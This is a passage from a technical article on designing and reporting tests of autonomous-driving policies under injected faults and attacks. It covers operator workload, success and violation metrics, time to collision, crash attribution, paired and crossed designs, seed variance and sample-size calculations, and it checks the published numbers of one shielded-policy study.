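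The order in which an operator answers cars can matter as much as the speed. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the first car in the queue can't move until the thirtieth does, answering them in order wastes the operator's time. A simulator that puts each car on its own road would not reproduce this problem.

Time pressure may also lead to hasty answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote operator. The senator's report doesn't link the mistake to workload, but the incident shows why testers should score whether each answer was correct. An operator who immediately approves everything will keep waits short and may report little effort.

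A test of this kind of supervision could have one operator oversee eight simulated cars in two sessions. The same sensor fault would reach the cars several minutes apart in one session and all at once in the other. Because the number of faults would be identical, any difference in waiting times, wrong answers or NASA-TLX scores would come from the timing. The simultaneous session also represents an attack in which an adversary makes many cars send the operator harmless questions, so that the car in real trouble has to wait. Such an attack would hardly show up in takeover counts.

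## Measuring safety and robustness

Apart from operator takeovers and workload, the measures describe what happened to the car. Most of these are ratios, so two teams can publish different figures for the same drives if one divides by episodes and the other by kilometres.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Successful episodes / episodes | Share | All episodes |
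| Return | Σ rₜ over an episode | Reward points | Average over all episodes |
| Violations per episode | Violations / episodes | Count | All episodes |
| Violations per kilometre | Violations / distance driven | Per km | All driving, pooled |
| Time to collision | Gap / closing speed | Seconds | Moments when the gap is closing |
| Time to violation | Time of violation − start of disturbance | Seconds | Disturbed episodes with a violation |
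| Recovery time | Time of recovery − end of disturbance | Seconds | Disturbed episodes with a recovery |
| Attack success rate | Attacked episodes with the stated harm / attacked episodes | Share | Attacked episodes |
| Disengagement rate under attack | Attacked episodes with a takeover / attacked episodes | Share | Attacked episodes |

### When a drive counts as a success

Huang and colleagues count an episode as a success if the car reaches its destination. Jha and colleagues also require it to arrive within a fixed time, and Bench2Drive requires it to complete the route without any infraction. A car that clips a traffic cone and arrives late succeeds under Huang and colleagues' rule but fails under the other two.

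When an operator can take over, the tester must also decide how to count the episodes the operator rescues. Suppose that in 100 attacked episodes, the car arrives on its own in 50, arrives after a takeover in 25, and crashes in 25. The success rate is 75% if rescued episodes count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 67% (50 out of 75) if the tester leaves them out. Leaving them out is the worst option because it removes the episodes that were hardest for the policy. Reporting unaided and assisted arrivals separately avoids the problem.

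The rates also have to fit together. If a successful episode can't contain a crash, then

success rate + crash rate ≤ 1

over the same episodes, and the remainder consists of timeouts and other endings. Rounding to two decimals can raise the sum to 1.01 at most. A success rate of 0.70 and a crash rate of 0.45 would mean that at least 15% of episodes were both successes and crashes. The likely explanations are that the two rates cover different episodes, as HACO's published rates under false commands must, or that the success rule allows crashes. A similar limit applies to takeovers, since the share of unaided arrivals and the share of episodes with a takeover can't add up to more than 1 either.

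Return is a poor substitute for success rate. Huang and colleagues note that return varies with road length and traffic density. It also depends on each simulator's reward formula. HAIM-DRL's average return was higher in CARLA than in MetaDrive (1,591 versus 354), even though its success rate was lower (0.38 versus 0.85).

### Counting violations

Studies differ as much in how they define a violation as in how they define success. Huang and colleagues count collisions with vehicles and obstacles, and Wasif and colleagues also count lane departures. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), which generates dangerous scenes for driving systems in CARLA, counts collisions with other vehicles, crossing a solid line, running a red light, and standing still for more than 15 seconds when the way is clear. The last criterion is useful in a disturbance test because a policy may respond to bad data by stopping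 permanently.

The tester also has to decide when one violation ends and the next begins. A car that scrapes along a barrier for two seconds has 20 violations if the software counts every control step, but one if it counts each contact. If a collision ends the episode, the average number of collisions per episode can't exceed 1, so readers can also check reported averages against that limit.

Violations per episode make a car that hardly moves look safer than it is. In the HAIM-DRL experiments, the behaviour-cloning policy had 1.05 violations per episode and HAIM-DRL had 0.76, but behaviour cloning earned a return of 36, compared with 354 for HAIM-DRL. If return is roughly proportional to distance here, behaviour cloning had about 14 times as many violations per kilometre.

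Testers should calculate violations per kilometre by dividing total violations by total distance. Suppose one drive covers 1 kilometre and another covers 0.1, with one violation each. The pooled rate is 2/1.1, or about 1.8 per kilometre, whereas the average of the two separate rates is 5.5. Averaging lets very short drives dominate the result, and the average is undefined if a car never leaves its starting point.

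### Scores that mix progress and safety

Under the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty that multiplies route completion in CARLA's driving score is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight. The weight is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a fixed object and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle scores 100/1.7, or 59. A car that stops safely halfway scores 50.

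Earlier versions multiplied the score by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The CARLA Leaderboard changed this in March 2025 because participants had learned to end their drives early. For example, a car that hits a vehicle in every fifth of the route would score 7.8 under the old formula if it finished, but 14.4 if it stopped after two fifths. The new formula gives more for finishing (22.2) than for stopping (16.7). Scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

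The mixture can still reward the wrong behaviour. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, narrowed the gap between two parked cars until the test vehicle could no longer fit safely. SimLingo touched the parked cars in all 12 runs with a blocked gap and averaged 52.2, while TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 and averaged 40.6. BridgeDrive also touched the cars in every run but averaged only 36.1, so forcing a way through doesn't always score higher than stopping.

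Their alternative, decision accuracy, gives equal weight to going when the road is passable and stopping when it isn't:

DA = ½ [ P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked) ]

On this measure, a car that always stops scores 0.5 and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. On the scene families that included blocked roads, the rule-based expert scored 0.74 and the best learned model, TFv6, scored 0.60. A disturbance test could use the same measure with a real obstacle in half the scenes and a phantom obstacle in the other half, so that a car that brakes for everything would score at most 0.5.

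Bulat and colleagues also estimate the gap width at which a car's chance of passing cleanly crosses one half. The equivalent for a disturbance is the steering offset or delay at which the success rate falls to one half. This threshold summarises results across a range of disturbance strengths in one number with a physical unit, but it doesn't exist for a policy that succeeds less than half the time without a disturbance.

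### How close the car came

Because crashes are rare, testers often measure near misses too, usually by time to collision (TTC). A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a TTC of four seconds. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) treats TTC as infinite when the gap isn't closing.

The same study also uses the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. In this example it is 0.6 metres per second squared. If the gap were 40 metres and the closing speed 10 metres per second, the TTC would still be four seconds, but the car would have to brake twice as hard.

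Testers usually compare the lowest TTC in each episode with a threshold. *AgentDrive* (2026) classifies anything below 0.5 seconds as unsafe and anything below 1 second as a near miss. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) treats anything below 4 seconds as a concern. Chen and colleagues report minimum TTCs between 0.85 and 5.70 seconds for clean runs of OpenPilot in six scenarios. Three of these scenarios fall below 4 seconds, one falls below 1 second, and none falls below 0.5 seconds.

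Yet half the runs in the 0.85-second scenario ended in an accident, and TTC is zero at impact, so the 0.85 is probably an average over crashes and safe runs. The share of episodes in which TTC falls below a threshold is more informative, and it can still be computed when some episodes have an infinite TTC throughout.

This form of TTC covers only motion along the lane, so if a steering offset pushes a car towards another one driving alongside at the same speed, the TTC stays infinite until they touch. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a two-dimensional version that predicts the area each vehicle will occupy and finds the earliest overlap. Crossing paths can also be assessed with post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle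 Experiments* (2025), researchers could calculate it only when the pedestrian crossed in front of the vehicle, whereas TTC also covered pedestrians who stopped short.

All these measures should use the simulator's true positions. If the tester uses the corrupted LiDAR readings instead, the results will include near misses with phantom obstacles.

### How quickly things go wrong, and right again

Jha and colleagues introduced the time from an injected fault to the first traffic violation as a measure of how long the system has to recover. This time is defined only for episodes that contain a violation, so its average can be misleading. Suppose policy A commits a violation in 10 of 100 episodes, after two seconds on average, and policy B in 60 of 100, after six seconds. B has the better average but is far more dangerous. The share of episodes still free of violations after one, two, five and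 ten seconds shows both how often violations occur and how soon.

This measure also shows whether an operator could have helped, which was impossible in most of the steering attacks by Zhou and colleagues.

There seems to be no standard definition of recovery time. One workable rule is that the car has recovered when it comes within 0.3 metres of its lane centre and within 1 metre per second of its speed in the clean run, and stays there for two seconds. These limits are illustrative. The two speeds should be compared at the same place on the road, because a car that braked will reach each point later than it did in the clean run. If recovery time is measured from the end of the disturbance, every car that recovers while the signal is still false scores zero, whereas measuring from the onset shows which of them recovered sooner. Either starting point works if the tester states which one was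 used and reports how many cars never recovered.

*RACF* (2026) comes close to such a measure. It tested a car by attacking its recognition of stop signs during the critical braking period and recording how late the brakes came on. The car failed the trial if it braked too late to stop at a safe distance. This is a good rule because a car that recovers too slowly may be no safer than one that doesn't recover at all.

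### Which crashes belong to the attack

Wasif and colleagues attack in bursts of five seconds every 30 seconds, so a full episode of 100 seconds contains about three. If each burst has a 10% chance of causing a crash, and the bursts are independent, the chance per episode is

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 0.27

The same policy therefore has an attack success rate of 10% per burst and 27% per episode. The per-episode rate also makes slow cars look worse, because a car that finishes in 40 seconds may be exposed to only one burst, while one that takes the full 100 seconds is exposed to three. Testers who use repeated bursts should also report crashes per burst delivered.

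Testers also have to decide how long after a burst they will blame a crash on it. Wasif and colleagues allow three seconds. With a five-second burst starting every 30 seconds, the bursts and windows together cover eight seconds out of 30, so about 27% of crashes with unrelated causes would fall inside them by chance. A ten-second window would raise that share to 50%. But a very short window can miss crashes that a burst caused, because a car that a false command has pushed off course may take longer than three seconds to hit something.

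The tester can use the clean runs to correct for this by marking the same windows in them, as if bursts had occurred, and counting the crashes inside. Any additional crashes in those windows in the attacked runs then give a better estimate of the attack's effect.

The disengagement rate should also be compared with the rate in runs without an attack, because some operators would have taken over anyway. A takeover before the first burst can't be a response to it. A low rate may also mean that the operator noticed less.

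### A paired example

Running each scene twice, once clean and once under attack, is also the clearest way to attribute failures. Suppose that of 100 scenes, 15 fail in the clean run, 34 fail in the attacked run, and 12 fail in both.

| | Passes when attacked | Fails when attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes clean | 63 | 22 | 85 |
| Fails clean | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The attacked runs alone give a failure rate of 34% across 100 scenes, but the policy also fails 12 of those 34 scenes without the attack. The attack accounts for the other 22 failures, which are 26% of the 85 scenes the policy passes without it. The overall failure rate rises by only 19 percentage points, from 15% to 34%, because the policy passes three scenes under attack that it otherwise fails. In those scenes, the attack may have made the car slow down just before a hazard.

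Those three scenes may also be noise. Bulat and colleagues found that a fixed seed doesn't reproduce a run in their CARLA set-up. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports the same problem and adds that CARLA doesn't record how many vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed, so two runs with identical settings may have different traffic. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), several other common simulators also vary between runs, partly because their programs run in parallel.

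A second clean run measures this variation. If four of the 85 scenes fail the second time, ordinary variation produces new failures in about 5% of scenes, and the share of scenes that fail because of the attack is closer to 21% than 26%.

Comparing several policies also requires giving them the same fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recorded a driving model's commands on an empty road and replayed them in scenes with obstacles, as if the model had missed every obstacle. Each safety system received the same bad commands, so any difference in the outcome came from the safety system. This method suits tests of shields, but it can't show how a policy recovers, because the replayed commands don't respond to what the car has just done.

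### Two meanings of "disturbance rate"

A "disturbance rate" in a results table is rarely related to corrupted signals. Huang and colleagues use the term for disruption of the traffic behind the car. Wasif and colleagues define it as the share of control steps in which acceleration exceeds a comfort limit, and don't mention other traffic. Although the definitions differ, Wasif and colleagues' table gives HACO and HAIM-DRL exactly the same rates as Huang and colleagues' main results.

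The rate is also easy to misread. At ten steps a second, the two rates printed for HAIM-DRL, 0.0023 and 0.023, mean one harsh step about every 43 seconds and one about every four seconds. A stationary car scores well on this measure, as it does on the faulty comfort scores in Bench2Drive. Huang and colleagues note that their imitation baselines had low rates because they barely moved. "Harsh-acceleration rate" and "speed lost by following traffic" would be clearer names for two different measures.

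### Can open-loop scores stand in?

Closed-loop tests take hours per model, so it would save time if a cheaper score predicted their results. The open-loop score that did well in the comparison by Wang and colleagues comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second planned path. The formula is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable surface, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a serious failure in either can reduce the total to zero.

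Of the 15 methods whose published results were collected, eight had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The table gives rank correlations with Bench2Drive's driving score, where 1 means an identical order.

| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 | 8 |
| Progress | 0.83 | 8 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 0.71 | 8 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | 8 |
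| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 | 8 |
| Distance from the recorded path | −0.36 | 7 |

Multiplying only the scores for no at-fault collisions (NC), drivable area compliance (DAC) and ego progress (EP) predicts the eight methods' closed-loop ranking as well as the full score does, because the methods barely differ in comfort or time to collision.

These correlations don't show that avoiding collisions matters less than progress. With eight methods, a correlation below about 0.74 could plausibly be due to chance, and only the top two rows reach that level. The collision scores also range only from 97.8 to 99.5, which makes it hard to distinguish the methods. SafeDrive has the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score, and excluding it raises the collision correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67.

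Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to penalties for slow driving. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rules they describe using, which report slow driving separately and relax the time limit. The choice of rules matters, since Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 with speed penalties in the driving score and 73.86 without them. Scores also vary by about five points between seeds.

None of these results involved an injected fault or attack, which is the more serious limit for a disturbance test. PDMS could help discard weak policies before the resource-intensive closed-loop runs, which are still needed to test recovery.

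### The minimum results table

A results table needs at least four rows for each policy and disturbance: clean and attacked, each with and without the operator. Each episode should have exactly one outcome, so that the outcome percentages add up to 100%. The first two rows below continue the 100-scene example, and the operator numbers are also invented.

| Run | Arrived unaided | Arrived after takeover | Crashed or left road | Timed out | Episodes with a takeover |
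|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, policy alone | 85 | n/a | 11 | 4 | n/a |
| Attacked, policy alone | 66 | n/a | 27 | 7 | n/a |
| Clean, with operator | 80 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Attacked, with operator | 52 | 31 | 14 | 3 | 43 |

The attack raises failures from 15 to 34 without the operator and from 7 to 17 with the operator. The operator prevents 17 failures under attack, but would prevent 8 even in clean driving. Episodes with a takeover rise from 18 to 43, so the attack accounts for about 25 of them.

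Under attack, the car reaches its destination unaided in 66 scenes when there is no operator, but in only 52 when one is present. In most of the 14 scenes that make up the difference, the operator probably took over from a car that would have arrived on its own. Reporting only the 83% success rate for the attacked car with its operator would have hidden these takeovers.

Below the table, the tester should report the number of new failures among scenes passed without injected faults or attacks, the total distance, and the violations per kilometre. The tester should also report the time to violation and the recovery time, each with the number of episodes used to calculate it, and state the rules for counting a success, counting a violation, and attributing a crash to the attack, because nobody can recalculate the figures without them.

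## Making the comparison fair and the numbers reliable

Even a complete results table can lead readers to credit the wrong cause. Suppose one policy had a human teacher, was trained under attack and drives with a shield, while another had none of these. If the first does better, the table can't show which advantage mattered. The tester has to make the conditions equal or report how they differ, and run enough episodes to tell a real difference from luck.

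### What each policy had to work with

| Match or report | How a difference can mislead |
|---|---|
| Observations | 240 range readings can reveal a narrow obstacle that falls between the beams of a 72-reading sensor |
| Route information | A target point close to the car almost tells it where to steer |
| Reward | Crash penalties teach a policy things that a reward-free policy has to learn from its operator |
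| Simulator steps | Short training favours methods that learn fast over methods that end up better |
| Human hours | Demonstrating, supervising and designing a reward all take someone's time |
| Tuning | A baseline with borrowed settings may look weaker than it is |
| Shield | A good shield can rescue a mediocre policy |
| Exposure to the disturbance | A policy that practised under an attack has an advantage in a test that reuses it |

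Differences in reward between methods are easy to overlook. HACO learns without a reward, while RAIL has an operator and also penalties for violations and takeovers. If RAIL beats HACO, those penalties may be part of the reason.

Giving every method the same settings doesn't tune them equally, because settings that suit one method may hold back another. Wasif and colleagues describe one shared set of learning rates and batch size, which they chose by grid search. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) report that a new algorithm easily beat DQN, a standard method, on a simulated moon landing when DQN used settings from a different task. DQN improved so much after they retuned it that the original comparison was misleading.

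They recommend trying the same number of settings for every method, then retraining the chosen version with new seeds. Retraining matters because the best score among 20 settings is partly due to luck. A tester who invented one of the methods should probably spend extra effort on the others, since the tester already knows how to make their own method work.

The rule for choosing the final version also has to be the same for every policy. A policy's score rises and falls during training, so its best score is usually higher than its last. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that one method for playing Atari games seemed better than another only because its developers had reported a maximum. When both were scored the same way, the order reversed. Wasif and colleagues keep the version that does best on a separate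 set of validation scenes, which is a sound rule. Huang and colleagues report "the average of the maximum values observed at the last checkpoint", but it is unclear what they took the maximum of.

### A million steps or an hour of someone's time

Wasif and colleagues write that all their baselines had the same training budget as RAIL, but their results table lists a million steps for SAC and PPO, about 50,000 for the imitation methods and 30,000 for RAIL. Equal step counts wouldn't have been fair either, because the steps differ so much in kind between methods.

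The table shows what four methods used in the HACO experiments.

| Method | Steps in training | Steps with a person present | Steps driven by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, shaped reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 50,000 | At least 30,000 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30,000 | 8,316 |

SAC used the most simulator steps and the least human attention. Behaviour cloning used only slightly more steps than HACO, but a person drove for more than four times as many steps as with HACO.

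Training additional policies also takes more human time with HAIM-DRL than with SAC. Huang and colleagues report about 42 hours of training for the reinforcement learning methods and 65 minutes for HAIM-DRL. Ten more HAIM-DRL policies would need almost 11 hours of supervision, plus rests, while ten more SAC policies would need only more computer time. On a real road, however, SAC's thousands of training violations would be real crashes.

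Step counts omit some human work, such as designing rewards. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of expert practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error. If someone spent a week adjusting SAC's reward, SAC required more human time than HACO did.

It is more useful to train each policy until its success rate levels off, and to plot that rate against simulator steps and human hours separately, than to stop SAC at 30,000 steps. Stopping it there would equalise the simulator steps, but it would mostly show that SAC learns slowly. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, HAIM-DRL reached a return of 300 after about 10,000 steps, while the other methods needed about 200,000. With both plots, readers can choose a policy according to the computing power and volunteer time they have.

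### The crossed design

The tester runs each policy with and without the shield, with and without the operator, and with and without an attack, for a total of eight conditions per policy. Comparing these conditions separates the effects of the policy, the shield and the operator. The table extends the earlier 100-scene example, again with invented numbers. Every arrival counts as a success, including those after a takeover.

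| Who drives | Success, clean | Success, attacked | Loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| Policy and shield | 83 | 76 | 7 |
| Policy and operator | 93 | 83 | 10 |
| Policy, shield and operator | 92 | 87 | 5 |

Each question then has its own contrast.

| Question | Contrast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the shield get in the way of normal driving? | 83 − 85 | It costs 2 |
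| Does it help under attack? | 76 − 66 | It adds 10 |
| How much of the attack's damage does it remove? | 19 − 7 | 12 |
| Does it still help when an operator is present? | 87 − 83 | It adds 4 |
| Does the operator still help when there is a shield? | 87 − 76 | They add 11 |

The shield's benefit is ten points without an operator and four with one, because the two prevent some of the same crashes. Adding their separate benefits would therefore overstate their combined benefit. To see whether the shield makes the operator's job easier, the tester should compare takeovers and workload with and without the shield.

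Comparing training methods means comparing the same row across policies. Comparing RAIL with its shield to HACO without one mixes the effect of training with the effect of the shield. Putting RAIL's shield around HACO would separate the two, as long as the shield can use HACO's inputs. A policy that always trained with a shield may also have come to depend on it, so removing the shield for the test could make the policy look worse than one that trained without a shield. Training one version of the policy with the shield and one without would show whether this happens.

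Six policies in eight conditions make 48 combinations, half of which need an operator. The tester can run the other half by computer and use operators only for the two most promising policies, which leaves eight conditions.

### Seeds, scenes and people

A success rate can vary for three unrelated reasons: a different training seed produces a different policy, a different set of scenes may be harder, and a different operator may react later.

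Seeds matter because training depends on chance from the first step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". A handful of seeds may not be much better if training occasionally goes badly wrong. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of trained agents fail badly, and the chance that ten runs contain none of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so most ten-seed experiments would miss the problem.

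The published standard deviations are already large enough to make the ranking uncertain. For n seeds with standard deviation s, a 95% interval for the average extends t·s/√n on each side, where t is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five. HACO's 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over three seeds, becomes 0.83 ± 0.10. SAC's 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over five seeds, becomes 0.82 ± 0.22, which extends past 1. These intervals are rough because the formula assumes that results are normally distributed across seeds.

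Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap to compute confidence intervals for experiments with three to ten runs. The software draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. If a test includes several types of scene, the software should draw runs separately within each type. Agarwal and colleagues found that the interval is too narrow with only three runs, so an interval calculated from HACO's three runs would understate the uncertainty.

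They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. It gives steadier comparisons across many games, but Patterson and colleagues warn that it can hide rare, catastrophic failures. Safety tests are meant to find those failures, so they should report the results for every seed.

A buyer who wants to know how the next trained policy will drive needs a tolerance interval rather than an interval for the average. A tolerance interval is meant to contain a stated share, such as 90%, of all the policies the method would produce. With more seeds, it stays as wide as the real differences between policies, while the interval for the average shrinks towards zero width.

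Reported standard deviations are also worth checking. Huang and colleagues list SAC-Lag's success rate as 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.79. Five numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.55, so the reported 0.79 must be wrong.

Even good practice may not produce a clear ranking. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per environment. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size. A tester who can run only ten seeds should ask a narrower question, such as whether a shield reduces crashes from one steering fault.

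Repeating the training doesn't help with the third source of variation. One person took part in each HACO experiment, and one driver with seven years' experience supervised HAIM-DRL. Suppose success rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 between operators and 0.05 between seeds. With one operator and five seeds, the standard error for operators in general is

√(0.10² + 0.05²/5) ≈ 0.10

With five operators and one seed each, it is

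√((0.10² + 0.05²)/5) = 0.05

The second plan needs the same number of training sessions as the first and halves the uncertainty. The first plan also looks far more precise than it is. Its five results come from one operator and differ only because of the seeds, so the standard error calculated from them is about 0.02. The true standard error would still be 0.10 even with 100 seeds for that operator.

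The numbers above are invented, but real operators do differ. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) had 40 people guide a simulated car as it learned to overtake. Operators asked to provide continuous supervision steered for 25% of the steps on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Cars guided by proficient operators earned an average reward of −0.21, compared with −0.48 for the others.

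The second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and Wu and colleagues concluded that their method doesn't require skilled operators. That conclusion is too strong, because the result leaves the question open. The gap is about 1.7 standard deviations, and a gap that large usually misses significance only when the groups are very small or the test is weak.

### Balancing practice and fatigue

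Using the same operators in every condition removes many of the differences between people from the comparison, but operators also improve with practice, get tired and learn what the faults look like. If everyone drives without the shield first, any improvement from practice will look like an effect of the shield.

The remedy is to vary the order. Suppose the conditions are SAC alone (A), SAC with the shield (B), HACO alone (C) and HACO with the shield (D). Four groups of operators can take them in these orders:

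| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Across the groups, each condition appears once in every position and follows each of the others exactly once. The groups should be equal in size, so the number of operators must be a multiple of four. Each block should mix clean and attacked drives, and the scenes should rotate between conditions so that no operator encounters the same fault on the same bend twice.

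This cancels the effect of practice when practice helps every condition equally. It doesn't correct the comparison if driving with a shield makes operators less watchful afterwards. To check for that, the tester can compare conditions using only each operator's first block, which no earlier condition has influenced.

The same problem affects training. A person who teaches HACO five times is probably a better teacher by the fifth, so if HAIM-DRL always comes second, it gets the more experienced teacher. Alternating the methods fixes this without extra work.

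### How many episodes

For a success rate p measured over n independent episodes, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n )

With p = 0.68 and n = 50, this is 0.13, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.81.

RAIL's success rate under false commands was 0.68 and HAIM-DRL's was 0.62. Wasif and colleagues don't state how many attacked episodes they ran. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size (80% power), each policy needs about

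n = 7.85 [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.218 + 0.236) / 0.06² ≈ 990 episodes

where 7.85 is the factor for 95% confidence and 80% power. With 50 episodes each, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 10%. Smaller gains need even more. *Sky-Drive* (2025), which describes a simulation platform, reports that HAIM-DRL raised the success rate from HACO's 0.35 to 0.38 over three seeds. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 4,000 episodes per policy.

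The episodes also have to be independent. Running 50 scenes 20 times each gives 1,000 episodes, but a scene that is hard the first time is usually hard the other 19 times. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scene, those 1,000 episodes give about as much information on a policy's overall success rate as single runs of 150 different scenes. If they all use one trained policy, they also don't show how a policy trained with another seed would perform.

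Pairing reduces the number. When both policies drive the same scenes with the same traffic, a scene that both pass or both fail doesn't help to separate them. Only the scenes where exactly one succeeds do. If b is the share that only the first policy passes and c the share that only the second passes, the number of scenes needed is about

n = 7.85 [ b + c − (b − c)² ] / (b − c)²

For the same six-point difference, this gives:

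| Scenes that only one policy passes | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 46% (results unrelated) | 990 |
| 30% | 650 |
| 16% | 340 |
| 10% | 210 |

Pairing therefore helps most when the policies fail in similar places. The policy and the traffic, like the injector, each need their own random seed. Otherwise, as Patterson and colleagues point out, two policies may face different starting conditions.

Making several comparisons requires stricter evidence for each one. Testing one policy against three baselines under two attacks involves six comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 26%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by six. Without pairing, this raises the number of episodes needed from 990 to about 1,500.

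A test with no crashes is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the true crash rate is p, the chance of no crashes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the crash rate of roughly 3/n. After 50 runs without a crash, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 crash-free runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The claim covers only scenes and disturbances like those in the test.

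### How many participants

A computer can drive 990 episodes overnight, but a human operator would need up to 27 hours. Tests with people must therefore rely on larger effects, paired conditions and more sensitive measures, such as reaction time or distance from the lane centre.

The driving-simulator study *Evaluating longitudinal speed control dynamics approaching work zones* found that comparable experiments had used 20 to 43 people. It calculated that 28 were needed to detect a medium-sized effect when everyone drives in all three conditions, and it recruited 41. Twenty-eight also suits four conditions in a balanced order, because it divides into four groups of seven. But the calculation applies to a continuous measure such as speed. If 28 people each experienced one fault and none crashed, the true crash rate could still be about 10%.

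Published calculations aren't always right. *From "warning" to "guidance"* uses the formula

N = Z²σ²/E²

with Z = 1.645, σ = 0.40 and E = 0.10, and reports a minimum of 17 people. Those inputs give 43. *Leveraging enhanced perceptual markings for accident prevention in long-range applications* gets 25 from almost the same inputs because it uses Z = 1.25 for 90% confidence, where the standard value is 1.645. Both recruited 30, fewer than their own method requires.

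More drives per person can't fully replace more people. University of Geneva (2026) advises that large samples are more likely to represent the population, and that seven repeats per person are too few to estimate reliably how an effect differs between individuals. The tester can use simulated data to compare different numbers of people and drives, as *glmm simulation tutorial* does for experiments in which both participants and test items vary. The software generates operators and scenes with plausible differences, runs the planned analysis, and counts how often it detects the effect built into the data. The tester can estimate those differences from a small pilot.

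Sometimes the budget limits how many operators a study can include. *Sample Size Justification* lists limited resources among the recognised reasons for choosing a sample size, alongside precision and statistical power. A study with 12 operators can still be useful if the report states that the budget limited the sample and gives the wide intervals around the estimates.

Exclusions can affect the results more than the sample size does. *Highly automated driving*, a study of what makes takeovers succeed, recruited 118 people and analysed 113. It excluded five for technical problems or for improper takeovers, such as losing control of the vehicle or not responding to the request. In a disturbance test, a failure to respond is a result, and excluding five people who didn't respond could turn a 4% failure rate into zero.

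### What to publish

- The simulator version, the scenes, and each policy's observations, route information and reward.
- The specification of every disturbance, and which policies met it in training.
- Simulator steps, human hours, the number of settings tried for each method, and the rule for choosing the final version.
- Results for every training seed, including the failures, and whether the shield was active in training.
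- One row per episode with the policy, seed, scene, condition, operator, position in the order and outcome.
- Step-by-step logs of the true and corrupted signals, and of the commands from the policy, shield and operator.
- The operators' experience, briefing, practice and display.
- The planned number of episodes and operators, with the calculation or the budget behind it.
- Every excluded run and person, with the reason, and the main results with and without them.

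## A published evaluation checked step by step

Wasif and colleagues' evaluation of RAIL, the shielded policy described at the start, is useful to check because they attempt most of what a disturbance test should include. They also print enough formulas and numbers for a reader to test many of their claims with a calculator. Some of these claims hold up well, but a few of the numbers can't be right.

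### How RAIL measures risk

The three cues behind RAIL's risk score have these formulas:

r₁ = σ( |κ_plan − κ_exec| / κ_max )

r₂ = exp( −d / (τv) )

r₃ = σ( (m − μ) / δ )

The curvature cue r₁ compares how sharply the route bends, κ_plan, with how sharply the car is turning, κ_exec. κ_max is the sharpest turn the car can make. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

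The collision cue r₂ depends on the distance d to the most threatening object, the closing speed v, and the time scale τ. With τ at 2 seconds, for example, the cue is 0.14 when a collision is 4 seconds away and 0.61 when it is 1 second away.

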